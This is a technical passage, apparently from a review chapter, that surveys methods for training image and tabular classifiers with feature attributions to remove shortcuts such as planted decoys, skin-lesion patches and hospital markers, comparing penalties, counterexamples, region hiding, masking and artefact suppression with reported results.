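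Two further experiments used familiar datasets with planted shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, each image shows a handwritten digit with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An unguided network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the normal accuracy. The other dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Unguided accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data, while the guided network did almost equally well with and without them.

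In all three cases the experimenters knew exactly where the misleading cue was, because they had put it there. The experiments therefore establish that the penalty can redirect a network when the annotations are perfect. (Results on realistic data are more mixed.)

### Why the penalty needs second derivatives

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the whole objective with respect to each parameter. The explanation loss already contains a derivative, so the program must differentiate twice:

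$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_i}$$

Each training step computes the output, works backwards to get the input gradients, and then works backwards again through both calculations, so it must keep the intermediate results of both in memory. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory a network needs. In their measurements on Decoy MNIST, the increase was a little smaller, from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes, and the time for one pass through the data rose from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds. These increases hardly matter on a small network, but on a large one the extra memory can force the developer to use very small batches.

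Second derivatives also limit what a model can learn from the penalty. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so their slope jumps from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can reduce an input gradient by shrinking the weights around a unit, but the penalty's gradient provides no information about how to move the point at which the unit switches on. Ross and colleagues still obtained their results with ReLU networks.

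### Choosing λ

A model that gives the same output for every input has input gradients of zero, so its explanation loss is also zero. If λ is very large, the prediction loss is a negligible part of the sum, and training does little to move the network away from such a model. Ross and colleagues found that with a very large λ, their network did no better than random guessing.

The two-feature model does not have this problem. Its penalty applies only to the shortcut's weight, and as λ grows, the true feature's weight approaches 0.7. But a neural network uses the same parameters to process the grey square and the digit, so lowering the gradient on one often lowers it on the other. A large λ also makes the objective very steep in some directions, so training needs tiny steps to stay stable. When Rieger and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to photographs of skin lesions, the loss became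 NaN (not a number) at any step size above the very small one they settled on.

Developers normally choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. In the two-feature example, developers would reject every λ that corrects the model, because each lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ until the two losses are similar in size, and they report that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. At the unguided weights of the two-feature model, this rule gives a λ of about 0.28. That is the right order of magnitude but too small to reverse the weights, so the rule is better used to choose a starting value.

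A developer who has some data without the shortcut can use it to choose λ. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, picked the value with the highest accuracy on test images in which the shortcut was random. This is useful for comparing methods at their best, but it makes all of them look better than they would in practice, because a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut won't have such images.

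### Penalising wrong evidence or rewarding right evidence

The explanation loss could also penalize low attributions on features the model should use. Ross and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

In the two-feature model, a penalty of $\lambda(w_1 - \tau)^2$ pulls the true feature's weight towards a target $\tau$. The shortcut's weight is still free to fit the labels, so it settles at $0.9 - 0.63\,w_1$. If the target is 1, even a very large $\lambda$ leaves the shortcut with a weight of 0.27. If the target is 0.5, the shortcut keeps a weight of 0.59 and the model still follows it. The true feature can get the larger weight only if the target is above 0.55. A penalty on wrong evidence avoids the problem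 of choosing a target because its target is zero.

The penalty's weakness is that someone must know which evidence is wrong. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that pointing out the right evidence is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. They also argue that if the developer already knows the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective. Ross and colleagues had defended the penalty because annotations may be imprecise. Deleting the marked pixels would destroy any useful ones among them, whereas a penalty only discourages the model from using them.

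An annotator can avoid part of this dispute by outlining the right evidence and treating everything outside the outline as wrong. In the experiment with tiny images, penalising every pixel except the corners brought accuracy to 95% with fewer than 100 training examples, while unguided networks needed almost 10,000. But the network can still use anything inside the outline, including any shortcut that lies there. Dembinsky and colleagues tested both this penalty and one that matches the attribution to the outline, and found that each improved how the attributions looked more reliably than it changed the models' behaviour.

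Rewarding evidence can also mean giving more importance to a feature that one might expect to hide, such as race. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, the rate at which a network recommended jail was 0.47 for black defendants and 0.22 for white defendants. Hiding race from the network changed the rates only to 0.44 and 0.23, since features such as age are distributed differently in the two groups. Rieger and colleagues then pushed the network to give race *more* importance, so that it could learn how race relates to the other features. The rates fell to 0.39 and 0.20 with no loss of accuracy, but a large gap remained, and the rate for black defendants varied by about 0.04 across five runs.

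### Learning from the right evidence without attributions

Tao and Shokri propose a way to reward right evidence without using attributions. They object to the joint objective for two reasons. Attributions are often unfaithful, so penalizing them may not change what the model relies on. The two losses may also push the parameters in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving the model stuck in a poor state.

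Their method splits an image classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of internal features, and a final classifier that reads the list. Between the two they insert one additional linear layer, the mapping layer. Training then alternates between two stages:

1. The network processes a batch of images as usual, and the prediction loss updates all its parameters.
2. The extractor processes the same images again with everything outside the annotated region blacked out. The program compares these features with those that the mapping layer produces from the full image, and it updates only the mapping layer, to make the two more alike.

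The mapping layer thus learns to filter out whatever the rest of the image adds. Each explanation in this method is an annotation marking a small region of the image. When the task is to tell a cartoon fox with a triangular head from a cat with a round one, the annotation is a square around one corner of the fox's head or part of the curve of the cat's. When the task is to tell apart two species of blue bird that differ mainly in beak size, the annotation is a square around the beak.

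Tao and Shokri trained networks on 50 fox and cat images and tested them on plain triangles and circles, which the same rule separates. Accuracy was 77% with their method, 62% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 59% with labels alone. Networks trained separately on the same 50 images agreed with one another on 93% of test images with their method, compared with 60% with the gradient penalty and 56% with labels alone. The accuracy advantage shrank with 1,000 training images, to 92% against 85% for labels alone, and disappeared when one class made up only a tenth of those images.

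Their objection about cancelling pushes is weaker than it sounds. The pushes from any two losses cancel at the best compromise between them, by definition. In the two-feature example, the weights settle at 0.52 and 0.29 because the labels push the shortcut's weight up as hard as the penalty pushes it down. Cancellation is harmful only if it happens at a worse point, which is possible in a neural network. Tao and Shokri tested this by optimising both losses together while keeping the mapping layer. With 50 fox and cat images, the final accuracy was 75%, the same as with alternating stages. With 500 images, joint optimisation reached 80%, compared with 87% for alternating stages, and its accuracy varied much more from run to run. Alternating therefore seems to help in some settings, but it cannot explain the whole gain on the smallest datasets. All their tests used two classes and small networks.

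### Which attribution to use

The attribution inside the penalty must be fast to compute because training recomputes it constantly. Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST image with LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the image. At that rate, one pass through 60,000 images would have taken more than a day, while computing input gradients for the same images would have taken under three seconds.

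Gradients can be zero for a feature the output depends on, as with $\min(1, x)$ when $x > 1$, and then the penalty has nothing to correct. Integrated Gradients avoids this, but it requires computing many gradients for each attribution. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites a case in which training with Integrated Gradients took up to 30 times longer than normal.

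They propose Expected Gradients, which replaces the long sum with random samples:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The reference input $x'$ is a random training example, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the path between it and $x$. The attributions add up to the model's output for $x$ minus its average output over the training data. Sampling one pair of $x'$ and $\alpha$ per example gives a very noisy attribution, but the noise averages out over thousands of training steps, so one additional gradient per step is enough. Sampling references at random also removes the need to choose a fixed one.

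Expected Gradients becomes slow again when it uses many samples. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports 1.12 seconds per training step for Expected Gradients with 32 references on a large image network, and 0.0086 seconds for an alternative, X-Gradient. X-Gradient removes the constant terms from the network. Doubling the input then doubles the output, so the slope is the same all along the path from zero, and one gradient multiplied by the input equals Integrated Gradients exactly. However, the developer must use a network without constant terms.

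Grad-CAM is another common choice, according to Gao and colleagues. Researchers have used it to guide networks that answer questions about images or locate crack tips in materials. Its gradients run only from the output back to the last convolutional layer, so training on its maps requires second derivatives through only a small part of the network. But the maps are coarse, and each cell summarises a wide area of the image. A network could therefore carry information from a marker into neighbouring cells and use it there, while the cell over the marker gets a low attribution.

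Rieger and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether with contextual decomposition. The method splits the model's output score into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder $\gamma$. It starts at the input, where the split is obvious, and carries both parts forward through each layer. At a ReLU unit, the usual rule gives $\beta$ what the unit would have passed on if the group's contribution had arrived alone, and gives $\gamma$ the rest. The penalty is then

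$$\lambda \sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

where $S$ runs over the annotated groups of features in example $i$ and the target $e_{i,S}$ is zero for a group that should not matter. Because the calculation only goes forwards, a developer can freeze the early layers of an existing network and retrain the last few cheaply. A gradient penalty has to reach back to the input even then.

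Contextual decomposition can also score a single pixel separately from a group of pixels. Rieger and colleagues used this on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in testing. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, because a pixel alone conveys colour but not shape. Penalising input gradients also discourages the model from using shape, because the gradients don't separate shape from colour.

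| Attribution in the penalty | Accuracy, Decoy MNIST | Accuracy, ColorMNIST | Seconds per pass (Decoy MNIST) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 0.2% | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradient | 99.0% | 0.2% | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected Gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 31.0% | 17.1 | 0.068 |

All three penalties remove a shortcut that has a fixed place. Only contextual decomposition makes any progress against colour, and 31% is still poor for a task that anyone could solve by converting the images to grey. (Guessing gives 10%.)

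The two groups disagree about speed. Rieger and colleagues say their method is often far faster than gradient-based ones, and that Expected Gradients was too slow to test on skin images. Erion and colleagues reply that errors in the Rieger group's implementation of Expected Gradients caused the difference, and that Expected Gradients is often the faster of the two. The measurements in the table, which come from Rieger and colleagues, show almost no difference in time on a small network.

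It is also unclear how much the choice of attribution method affects results. Erion and colleagues found that a penalty that worked with Expected Gradients did not help when applied to input gradients. Yet Dembinsky and colleagues chose input gradients because they had ranked best in an earlier comparison, though the candidates differed only modestly.

Quintin, who reviews research for the AI safety website Alignment Forum, suggests a more direct way to test whether an attribution is useful for training. The experimenter marks *all* the useful features as irrelevant and raises λ until their attributions are close to zero. If the network remains accurate, it is using the features in a way the attribution doesn't detect. Ross and colleagues had already done something similar with their tiny images. When they penalised both rules, accuracy fell to chance, as it should. But they warn that this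 required a λ so large that it alone may have ruined the predictions.

### Human rationales or general preferences

Human rationales are expensive and imperfect targets. Tao and Shokri quote prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box on it. An image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label, so the boxes save money only if they reduce the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. In their experiments, the reduction ranged from a factor of three to a factor of ten. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators also make errors that don't arise with labels, such as drawing a boundary so coarsely that it cuts off part of the object. Penalizing attributions outside that boundary then teaches the model to ignore real evidence.

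Sometimes a rule can replace the annotator. In the skin images, the shortcut was a coloured patch that appears beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues automatically divided each image into segments and marked those whose colour differed strongly from that of typical Caucasian skin. The penalty seemed to work less well on patches close to that colour, perhaps because they were harder for the network to identify. In work on cracks, the target was the stress field around the crack's tip, taken from physics.

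Erion and colleagues dispense with targets for individual features and penalise attributions that lack some general property. For images, they prefer neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions:

$$\Omega_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j} \big|\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}\big|$$

A network can satisfy this formula by making all its attributions tiny. Dividing each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty prevents this. The resulting networks tolerated random noise better, but their ordinary accuracy on small colour photographs fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty gave a modest benefit and reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

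For data on gene activity, the preference is that related genes should have similar importance:

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\big(\bar{\phi}_i - \bar{\phi}_j\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{\phi}_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attribution over all patients, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between genes $i$ and $j$. This preference adds biological knowledge without requiring anyone to annotate individual patients. It improved predictions of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, and the improvement disappeared when Erion and colleagues replaced the links with random ones.

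Their third preference is for sparse models, which rely on few features. It rewards a high Gini coefficient of feature importance. Economists use this coefficient to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 when all features matter equally and close to 1 when one feature has all the importance. A simple penalty on total importance would work poorly because it would penalize a model that concentrates its importance on a single feature more than one that spreads half as much over a hundred features. Models trained with the Gini penalty on only 100 patients predicted ten-year survival more accurately than the tested alternatives.

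None of these preferences identifies a particular shortcut. A sparse and smooth attribution could highlight only the hospital's marker, and a preference for few features might even encourage a network to use the marker alone. Ross and colleagues describe a procedure for developers who suspect a shortcut but have no annotations. They train a network, mark the features with the largest input gradients as irrelevant, train another network with a penalty on its gradients for those features, and repeat. On the tiny images, the second network found the top-row rule without annotations. On Decoy MNIST, the second network ignored the grey squares and recovered normal accuracy, though some later ones began to use the squares again. A domain expert still has to decide which network relies on the right evidence, since several may fit the training data about equally well.

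## How else can attributions be used to change a model?

An explanation loss is only one way to use attributions to change a model. Weber and colleagues classify the methods by whether they change the loss, the training data, the network's intermediate features, the gradients used in training or the finished model. In *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, Samek (2024), who helped devise the classification, lists aims besides higher accuracy, including faster learning, resistance to attacks, lower energy use and better treatment of rare classes. Some methods need a person to judge whether the model relies on legitimate evidence, while others run automatically on labelled data.

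### Correcting the training data by hand

Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019 that users correct a model by supplying counterexamples. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the procedure. An explanation shows the user which part of a training image the model relied on. If that part is irrelevant, the user marks it, and a copy of the image without that part is added to the training data with the same label. The model must then classify the copy correctly without the shortcut.

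The training objective doesn't include the explanation, so the user can choose any attribution method, including slow ones such as LIME. Training needs no second derivatives, and the model doesn't have to be a neural network.

The two-feature model used earlier to illustrate the explanation loss gives an idea of how many corrections this takes. Its true feature agrees with the label in 85% of examples and its shortcut in 95%, and without guidance the model always follows the shortcut. Suppose annotators add copies in which the shortcut takes a random value, until the original examples make up a fraction $r$ of the data. This multiplies the shortcut's correlations with the label and with the true feature by $r$, and the weights become

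$$w_1 = \frac{0.7 - 0.567\,r^2}{1 - 0.397\,r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.459\,r}{1 - 0.397\,r^2}.$$

The true feature gets the larger weight once $r$ falls below about 0.78, which takes about 29 corrected copies for every 100 originals. With one copy per original, the true feature's weight is 0.62 and the other feature's is 0.25.

The copies must make the shortcut random, so that it no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the hospital's archive, only sick patients' X-rays have a marker. If annotators cover each marker with a patch of noise, every patch appears on a sick patient's image, and the network can learn that a patch in the corner also means pneumonia. The annotators would have to add patches to healthy patients' images too, or fill the gap realistically enough to leave no trace. Lang and colleagues took the second approach, using a generative network to produce new examples instead of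 adding noise.

### Hiding the regions that decide a prediction

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) create altered images without an annotator. They address not only shortcuts but also models that use too little of the valid evidence. For example, a network may recognise a swan by its head alone and misclassify it when the head is hidden, even though the neck and wings are still visible.

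For a photograph of a goose, each round of their method works as follows:

1. The network classifies the photograph, and the program picks a competing class, such as "coot", at random from those with the highest scores.
2. The program divides the photograph into regions and searches for a set $S$ whose removal turns the prediction from "goose" into "coot". Trying every set would take too long, so it adds one region at a time, always the one that most improves the score below.
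3. It fills the chosen regions with a mixture of a low-detail version of the image, a blurred version and the average colour.
4. It keeps the filled image only if the network's margin in favour of "goose" has shrunk but "goose" is still the prediction.
5. The network trains on both the original and the filled image, with the label "goose" for each.

Apart from a constant, the score in the second step is

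$$F(S) = a\,\big[p_{\text{coot}}(\text{without } S) - p_{\text{coot}}(\text{only } S)\big] + b\,\big[p_{\text{goose}}(\text{only } S) - p_{\text{goose}}(\text{without } S)\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a class. A set scores highly if the rest of the image looks like a coot and the set alone looks like a goose. The best results came with $a$ four times as large as $b$.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For out-of-distribution tests they used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-S, which contains sketches. The table gives the accuracies for CLIP, a network originally trained to match images with captions. LIMA is the attribution method they adapted for their search.

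| Training | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| Hiding regions chosen by Grad-CAM | 71.6% | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Hiding regions chosen by LIMA | 71.8% | 32.0% | 34.1% |
| Hiding regions whose removal flips the prediction | 72.4% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| The same, with the mixed filling | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |

The 18-point gain on ImageNet-R is large, but the attribution seems to account for little of it. Choosing the regions by the new search adds about 3 points, and the mixed filling adds the other 15. No variant in this comparison applies the mixed filling to randomly chosen regions, so it's unclear how much the choice of regions matters with that filling.

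For CLIP, Chen and colleagues trained only a final linear layer. That layer can only give different weights to features that CLIP already computes, so it cannot learn to detect a goose's neck. When they trained whole networks on ImageNet-1k, the gains were smaller. A vision transformer improved from 79.0% to 81.5% on ordinary photographs and from 37.1% to 40.8% on ImageNet-R. ResNet-101, a convolutional network, stayed at about 79% on photographs and rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on ImageNet-R. When trained on a smaller collection of low-resolution images, it gained much more on ImageNet-R, rising from 11.3% to 20.8%. The method took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.37 times as much memory.

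Weber and colleagues warn that the success of such methods depends on the attribution method, and these experiments are an example. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using LIMA to search for regions that change the prediction raised CLIP's accuracy from 89.5% to 91.1%. Using Grad-CAM instead lowered it to 89.1%, perhaps because Grad-CAM's coarse maps included a lot of background.

The method needs no human input beyond the labels, so it weakens good and bad evidence alike. It will blur the hospital's marker if a network relies on it, which pushes the network towards the lungs, but it will also blur parts of the lungs if the network relies on those, which pushes it towards the marker.

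### Masking the input

A more direct approach is to show the model only the parts of the input with favourable attributions. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) first trained ordinary classifiers and compared three attribution methods by deleting pixels in order of importance. They then used the best method, Integrated Gradients, to compute attributions for each image's correct class, set every pixel without a positive score to zero, and trained the classifiers further on the masked images.

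Accuracy on masked test images was higher than the original classifiers' accuracy on unmasked ones. It rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), from 87.3% to 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and from 66.3% to 97.6% on STL-10 (larger photographs).

The masks for the test images also depended on the correct class, so these gains don't show that the classifiers would do better in practice. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they wanted to know whether an ideal explanation could help a classifier.

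A linear classifier with two features shows why the masks are so powerful. Suppose the features contribute +3 and −5 to the score for "cat", and −1 and +2 to the score for "dog". The totals are −2 and 1, so the classifier predicts "dog". A mask made for "cat" keeps only the first feature, so "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores −1. A mask made for "dog" keeps only the second, so "cat" scores −5 and "dog" scores 2. The classifier predicts whichever class the mask was made for, even if that class is wrong, because the choice of features to keep already encodes the class.

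### Predicting useful attributions

A usable version must work without knowing the correct class of a new image. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, train a second network branch to predict what the attribution for the correct class would be. Training has two stages:

1. An ordinary classifier learns from the labels. SHAP then produces an attribution map of each training image for its correct class.
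2. The feature-extracting part of the classifier stays fixed. A new branch compresses each image into 512 numbers, from which a decoder tries to reconstruct the SHAP map. A new final classifier receives these numbers together with the original features.

With $z$ for the 512 numbers, $m$ for the original features and $r$ for the SHAP map, the second stage minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\big(C(m, z),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert r - D(z)\big\rVert^2,$$

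where $C$ is the final classifier and $D$ the decoder, and the squared error is averaged over the map. After training, the model computes $z$ from the image alone, so it needs neither the label nor SHAP. The decoder also supplies an attribution for each prediction at almost no extra cost.

Preparing the maps takes a lot of computation but no human input beyond the labels. SHAP evaluated the classifier 2,000 times per map, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 required 100 million evaluations.

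The table shows test accuracy before and after adding the second branch. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 68.0% → 70.7% | 36.2% → 39.5% | 52.6% → 55.9% |
| MobileNet | 94.6% → 96.3% | 76.7% → 79.4% | 91.1% → 95.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.1% → 98.4% | 87.9% → 89.1% | 98.8% → 99.0% |

The average gain is 2.2 percentage points. An older design with an attention branch, which learns without SHAP maps, gained 0.8 points on average in the same tests.

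Neither comparison isolates the effect of the SHAP maps. The new branch copies most of the classifier's architecture, so the combined model is roughly twice as large as the original, and the added size alone may make it more accurate. The obvious control would keep the branch and set $\lambda$ to zero, so that the branch learns only from the labels. Apicella and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.4 but do not report a run at zero.

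### Hiding what matters least

*X-SHIELD* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2024) includes a control of this kind. The method hides the least important parts of an image during training and penalises the network if its output changes. It therefore works through the loss but needs no target attribution.

The program divides each image into 64 squares, ranks them by the size of their input gradients, and replaces the lowest-ranked squares with the image's average colour. It then compares the predicted probabilities for the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and adds the following term to the training objective:

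$$L_{\text{hide}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the formula adds the divergences in both directions. The method needs no annotations, but a developer has to choose how many squares to hide. Hiding between 3% and about 25% of them worked best.

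Sevillano-García and colleagues trained two versions of EfficientNet on seven image collections. X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons, and its largest gain was 1.8 points, on photographs of flowers. The team compared the best of several X-SHIELD settings with a single result for ordinary training, which probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat.

The control hid randomly chosen squares. On the six smaller collections, X-SHIELD gained an average of 0.92 points over ordinary training and random hiding gained 0.81. Sevillano-García and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. But X-SHIELD produced models whose LIME explanations varied less from run to run, and the researchers recommend it for that reason.

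Hiding the least important squares is also unlikely to remove a shortcut. If a network depends on the hospital's marker, the marker's square ranks near the top and stays visible. The hidden squares are ones the network hardly uses, and the penalty makes it use them even less.

### Blocking gradients

Attributions can also control which parts of a network change during training. In ordinary gradient descent, every parameter $\theta_j$ moves by an amount proportional to its gradient. A developer can multiply that gradient by a factor $m_j$ that depends on the parameter's importance:

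$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If $m_j$ is 0, the parameter doesn't change at all.

Samek describes how Ede and colleagues (2022) used attributions in this way against catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose an earlier skill as they learn a new one. After the network learns its first task, relevance propagation identifies the units that matter for it. The developer prunes the others, freezes the relevant units and trains the rest of the network on the next task. The frozen units preserve the first skill, but each new task leaves fewer units for later ones. Someone has to supply labelled examples of each task and choose how many units to freeze. The method doesn't require anyone to check whether the network uses the right evidence, so a shortcut learned in the first task would be frozen too.

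### Finding artefacts by clustering attributions

An analyst who inspects attributions one at a time can easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few per cent of the images. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts attributions into groups so that the analyst can inspect a few typical cases from each.

SpRAy begins with the attribution maps of many images from one class. It measures the similarity $W_{ij}$ between each pair of maps and arranges the results in the matrix

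$$L = D - W,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $W$. The eigenvalues of $L$ indicate how many groups there are. If the maps fall into two groups with no similarity between them, exactly two eigenvalues are zero. With real maps, the groups overlap slightly, so the first few eigenvalues are small and then there is a jump. The position of the jump suggests the number of clusters.

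Suppose 80 of 100 aeroplane photographs have high attributions on the aircraft and 20 have them along the edge of the picture. The jump in the eigenvalues should come after the second, indicating two clusters, and the analyst can discover the problem by looking at one map from each. In the real analysis, one cluster of aeroplane photographs revealed an artefact at the image border. The clustering is automatic, but a person must decide which clusters reflect a fault, because an unusual cluster may consist of legitimate but rare cases, such as seaplanes.

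Samek points out that comparing maps pixel by pixel works badly when the same object appears in different positions, sizes or orientations. For example, a marker produces similar maps if it is always in one corner, but not if it moves around the image. Analysts can avoid this problem by clustering the network's internal features instead, since these may represent the marker similarly wherever it appears.

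### Suppressing an artefact inside the network

Once an analyst has found an artefact, a developer can try to remove its influence without editing any images. Anders and colleagues developed two methods for this, together called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both assume that the artefact shifts the activations of some layer (the numbers it produces) in a consistent direction $v$. The developer estimates this direction from images with and without the artefact.

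One method retrains the network. It adds the artefact's direction to the activations of other examples, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label, much as counterexamples do with images. The other method changes the finished network by inserting a step that removes the artefact's signal:

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - \bar a)\big)\,v$$

Here $a$ contains the activations for the current image, $\bar a$ is their average over clean images, and $v$ has length 1. The expression in brackets measures how far the image lies from the clean average along the artefact's direction. Subtracting that amount leaves all other directions unchanged. The correction needs no retraining, but it applies to every image, including those without the artefact. If signs of disease also shift the activations partly along $v$, the network loses that evidence too.

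The result therefore depends on estimating $v$ accurately. A common method is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of images and use its weights as $v$, but these weights can differ from the artefact's direction. Suppose one activation contains the artefact plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). The artefact changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0), and removing (1, −1) would wrongly alter the second activation too. Samek recommends the pattern-based concept activation vector, a newer estimate that avoids this error.

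A third method uses the same direction, $v$, in the training loss. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) penalise the network if its output changes when the activations move slightly along $v$. This is an input-gradient penalty applied inside the network, and it can target a visual concept that has no fixed place in the image. Rieger and colleagues struggled with this kind of shortcut when they tried to stop a network from relying on colour by penalising individual pixels.

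These methods suit medical images, which contain many traces of how doctors work. Samek describes a cycle of finding and removing artefacts that Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied to skin-lesion photographs from ISIC, a public collection. The analyst first identified ink marks on the skin, estimated their direction, located them in the images with relevance propagation and corrected the network. A second round dealt with sticking plasters and a third with rulers. The analysis is worth repeating because a network that can no longer use one shortcut may turn out to rely on another. A dermatologist would have to help decide whether to remove some artefacts, because the width of a lesion relative to a ruler could be useful evidence, whereas a plaster is irrelevant to the diagnosis of a tumour.

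### Pruning by relevance

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, but a small weight can have a large effect. A connection with a weight of 0.1 and an input of 50 contributes 5 to the next unit. A connection with a weight of 2 and an input of 0.5 contributes only 1, so removing it would do less harm.

Yeom and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to choose which units to prune. They summed each unit's relevance over a set of example images and removed the units with the lowest totals. Relevance scores add up to the same total in every layer, so they can be compared across layers. Gradients lack this property, so pruning by gradient may remove too much from a layer whose gradients happen to be small.

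One experiment pruned VGG, a large network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, to a specialist for cats and dogs, using ten example images per class and no further training. To choose which units to remove, it compared relevance with rules based on weights, on gradients and on an estimate of how much each removal would change the loss. Pruning is meant to make the model more efficient. It could also increase accuracy if the removed units had represented a shortcut, but only if the example images did not contain that shortcut. Otherwise those units would receive high relevance scores and be kept.

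### Do a model's own attributions add any information?

One can object that all these methods are circular. An attribution is calculated from the model and its input, so it adds no information to them. If a network has learned to rely on the hospital's marker, the marker will get a high attribution score, but the score won't show that relying on it is a mistake.

Information theory makes the objection precise. The mutual information $I(Y; X)$ measures how much knowing the input $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. For a fixed model with attribution $\phi(X)$,

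$$I\big(Y;\, X, \phi(X)\big) = I(Y;\, X),$$

because anyone who has the input and the model can compute the attribution. Adding it to the input cannot improve the best possible classifier.

Real networks, however, are not the best possible classifiers. The same equation holds for a mirrored copy of a photograph, yet mirrored copies often help in training. They contain nothing new about the scene, but by giving them the original label, the developer adds the assumption that a cat's mirror image is still a cat. Methods that hide regions also add assumptions. X-SHIELD is based on the assumption that the answer should not depend on the least important squares, while Chen and colleagues assume that an object is still recognisable when its most decisive parts are blurred. Such assumptions act as regularisation, restricting what the network can learn in the hope that it will generalise better.

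This reply explains how an automatic method can help, but gives the attribution only a minor role. Random hiding produced almost the same gain as X-SHIELD. One of the two methods hides the least important regions and the other hides the most important, yet both studies report improvements. These results are easier to explain if most of the benefit comes from hiding part of the input, whichever part it is, though the two studies used different networks and filled the hidden regions differently.

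The other reply applies to counterexamples and artefact clustering, where a person adds new information. The analyst knows that the border of a photograph has nothing to do with the aeroplane in it, but would be unlikely to think of mentioning this. The attribution shows the analyst that this knowledge is needed, and one judgement about a cluster can correct how the model treats hundreds of images. The attribution's value depends on its fidelity, because an unfaithful one directs the analyst to the wrong place.

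IMPACTX is an intermediate case. Its SHAP maps explain the score for the correct class, so they depend on both the image and the label. The label is already available during training, but the map turns it into a more detailed target with a score for each part of the image. This may make learning easier without adding outside knowledge.

The objection is strongest when a shortcut predicts the label in all the available data. If every sick patient's X-ray has a marker and no healthy patient's does, the data support "marker means pneumonia" at least as well as any rule about the lungs. An automatic method may happen to move a network from one rule to the other, but only someone who knows what the marker is can tell which rule is right.

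## Does training on attributions make predictions more accurate?

Guided models are usually about as accurate as unguided ones on data like the training data. They are often more accurate when conditions change, but the gains range from a fraction of a percentage point to tens of points, and some do worse. Much of this variation comes from how researchers change the conditions.

### The trade between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

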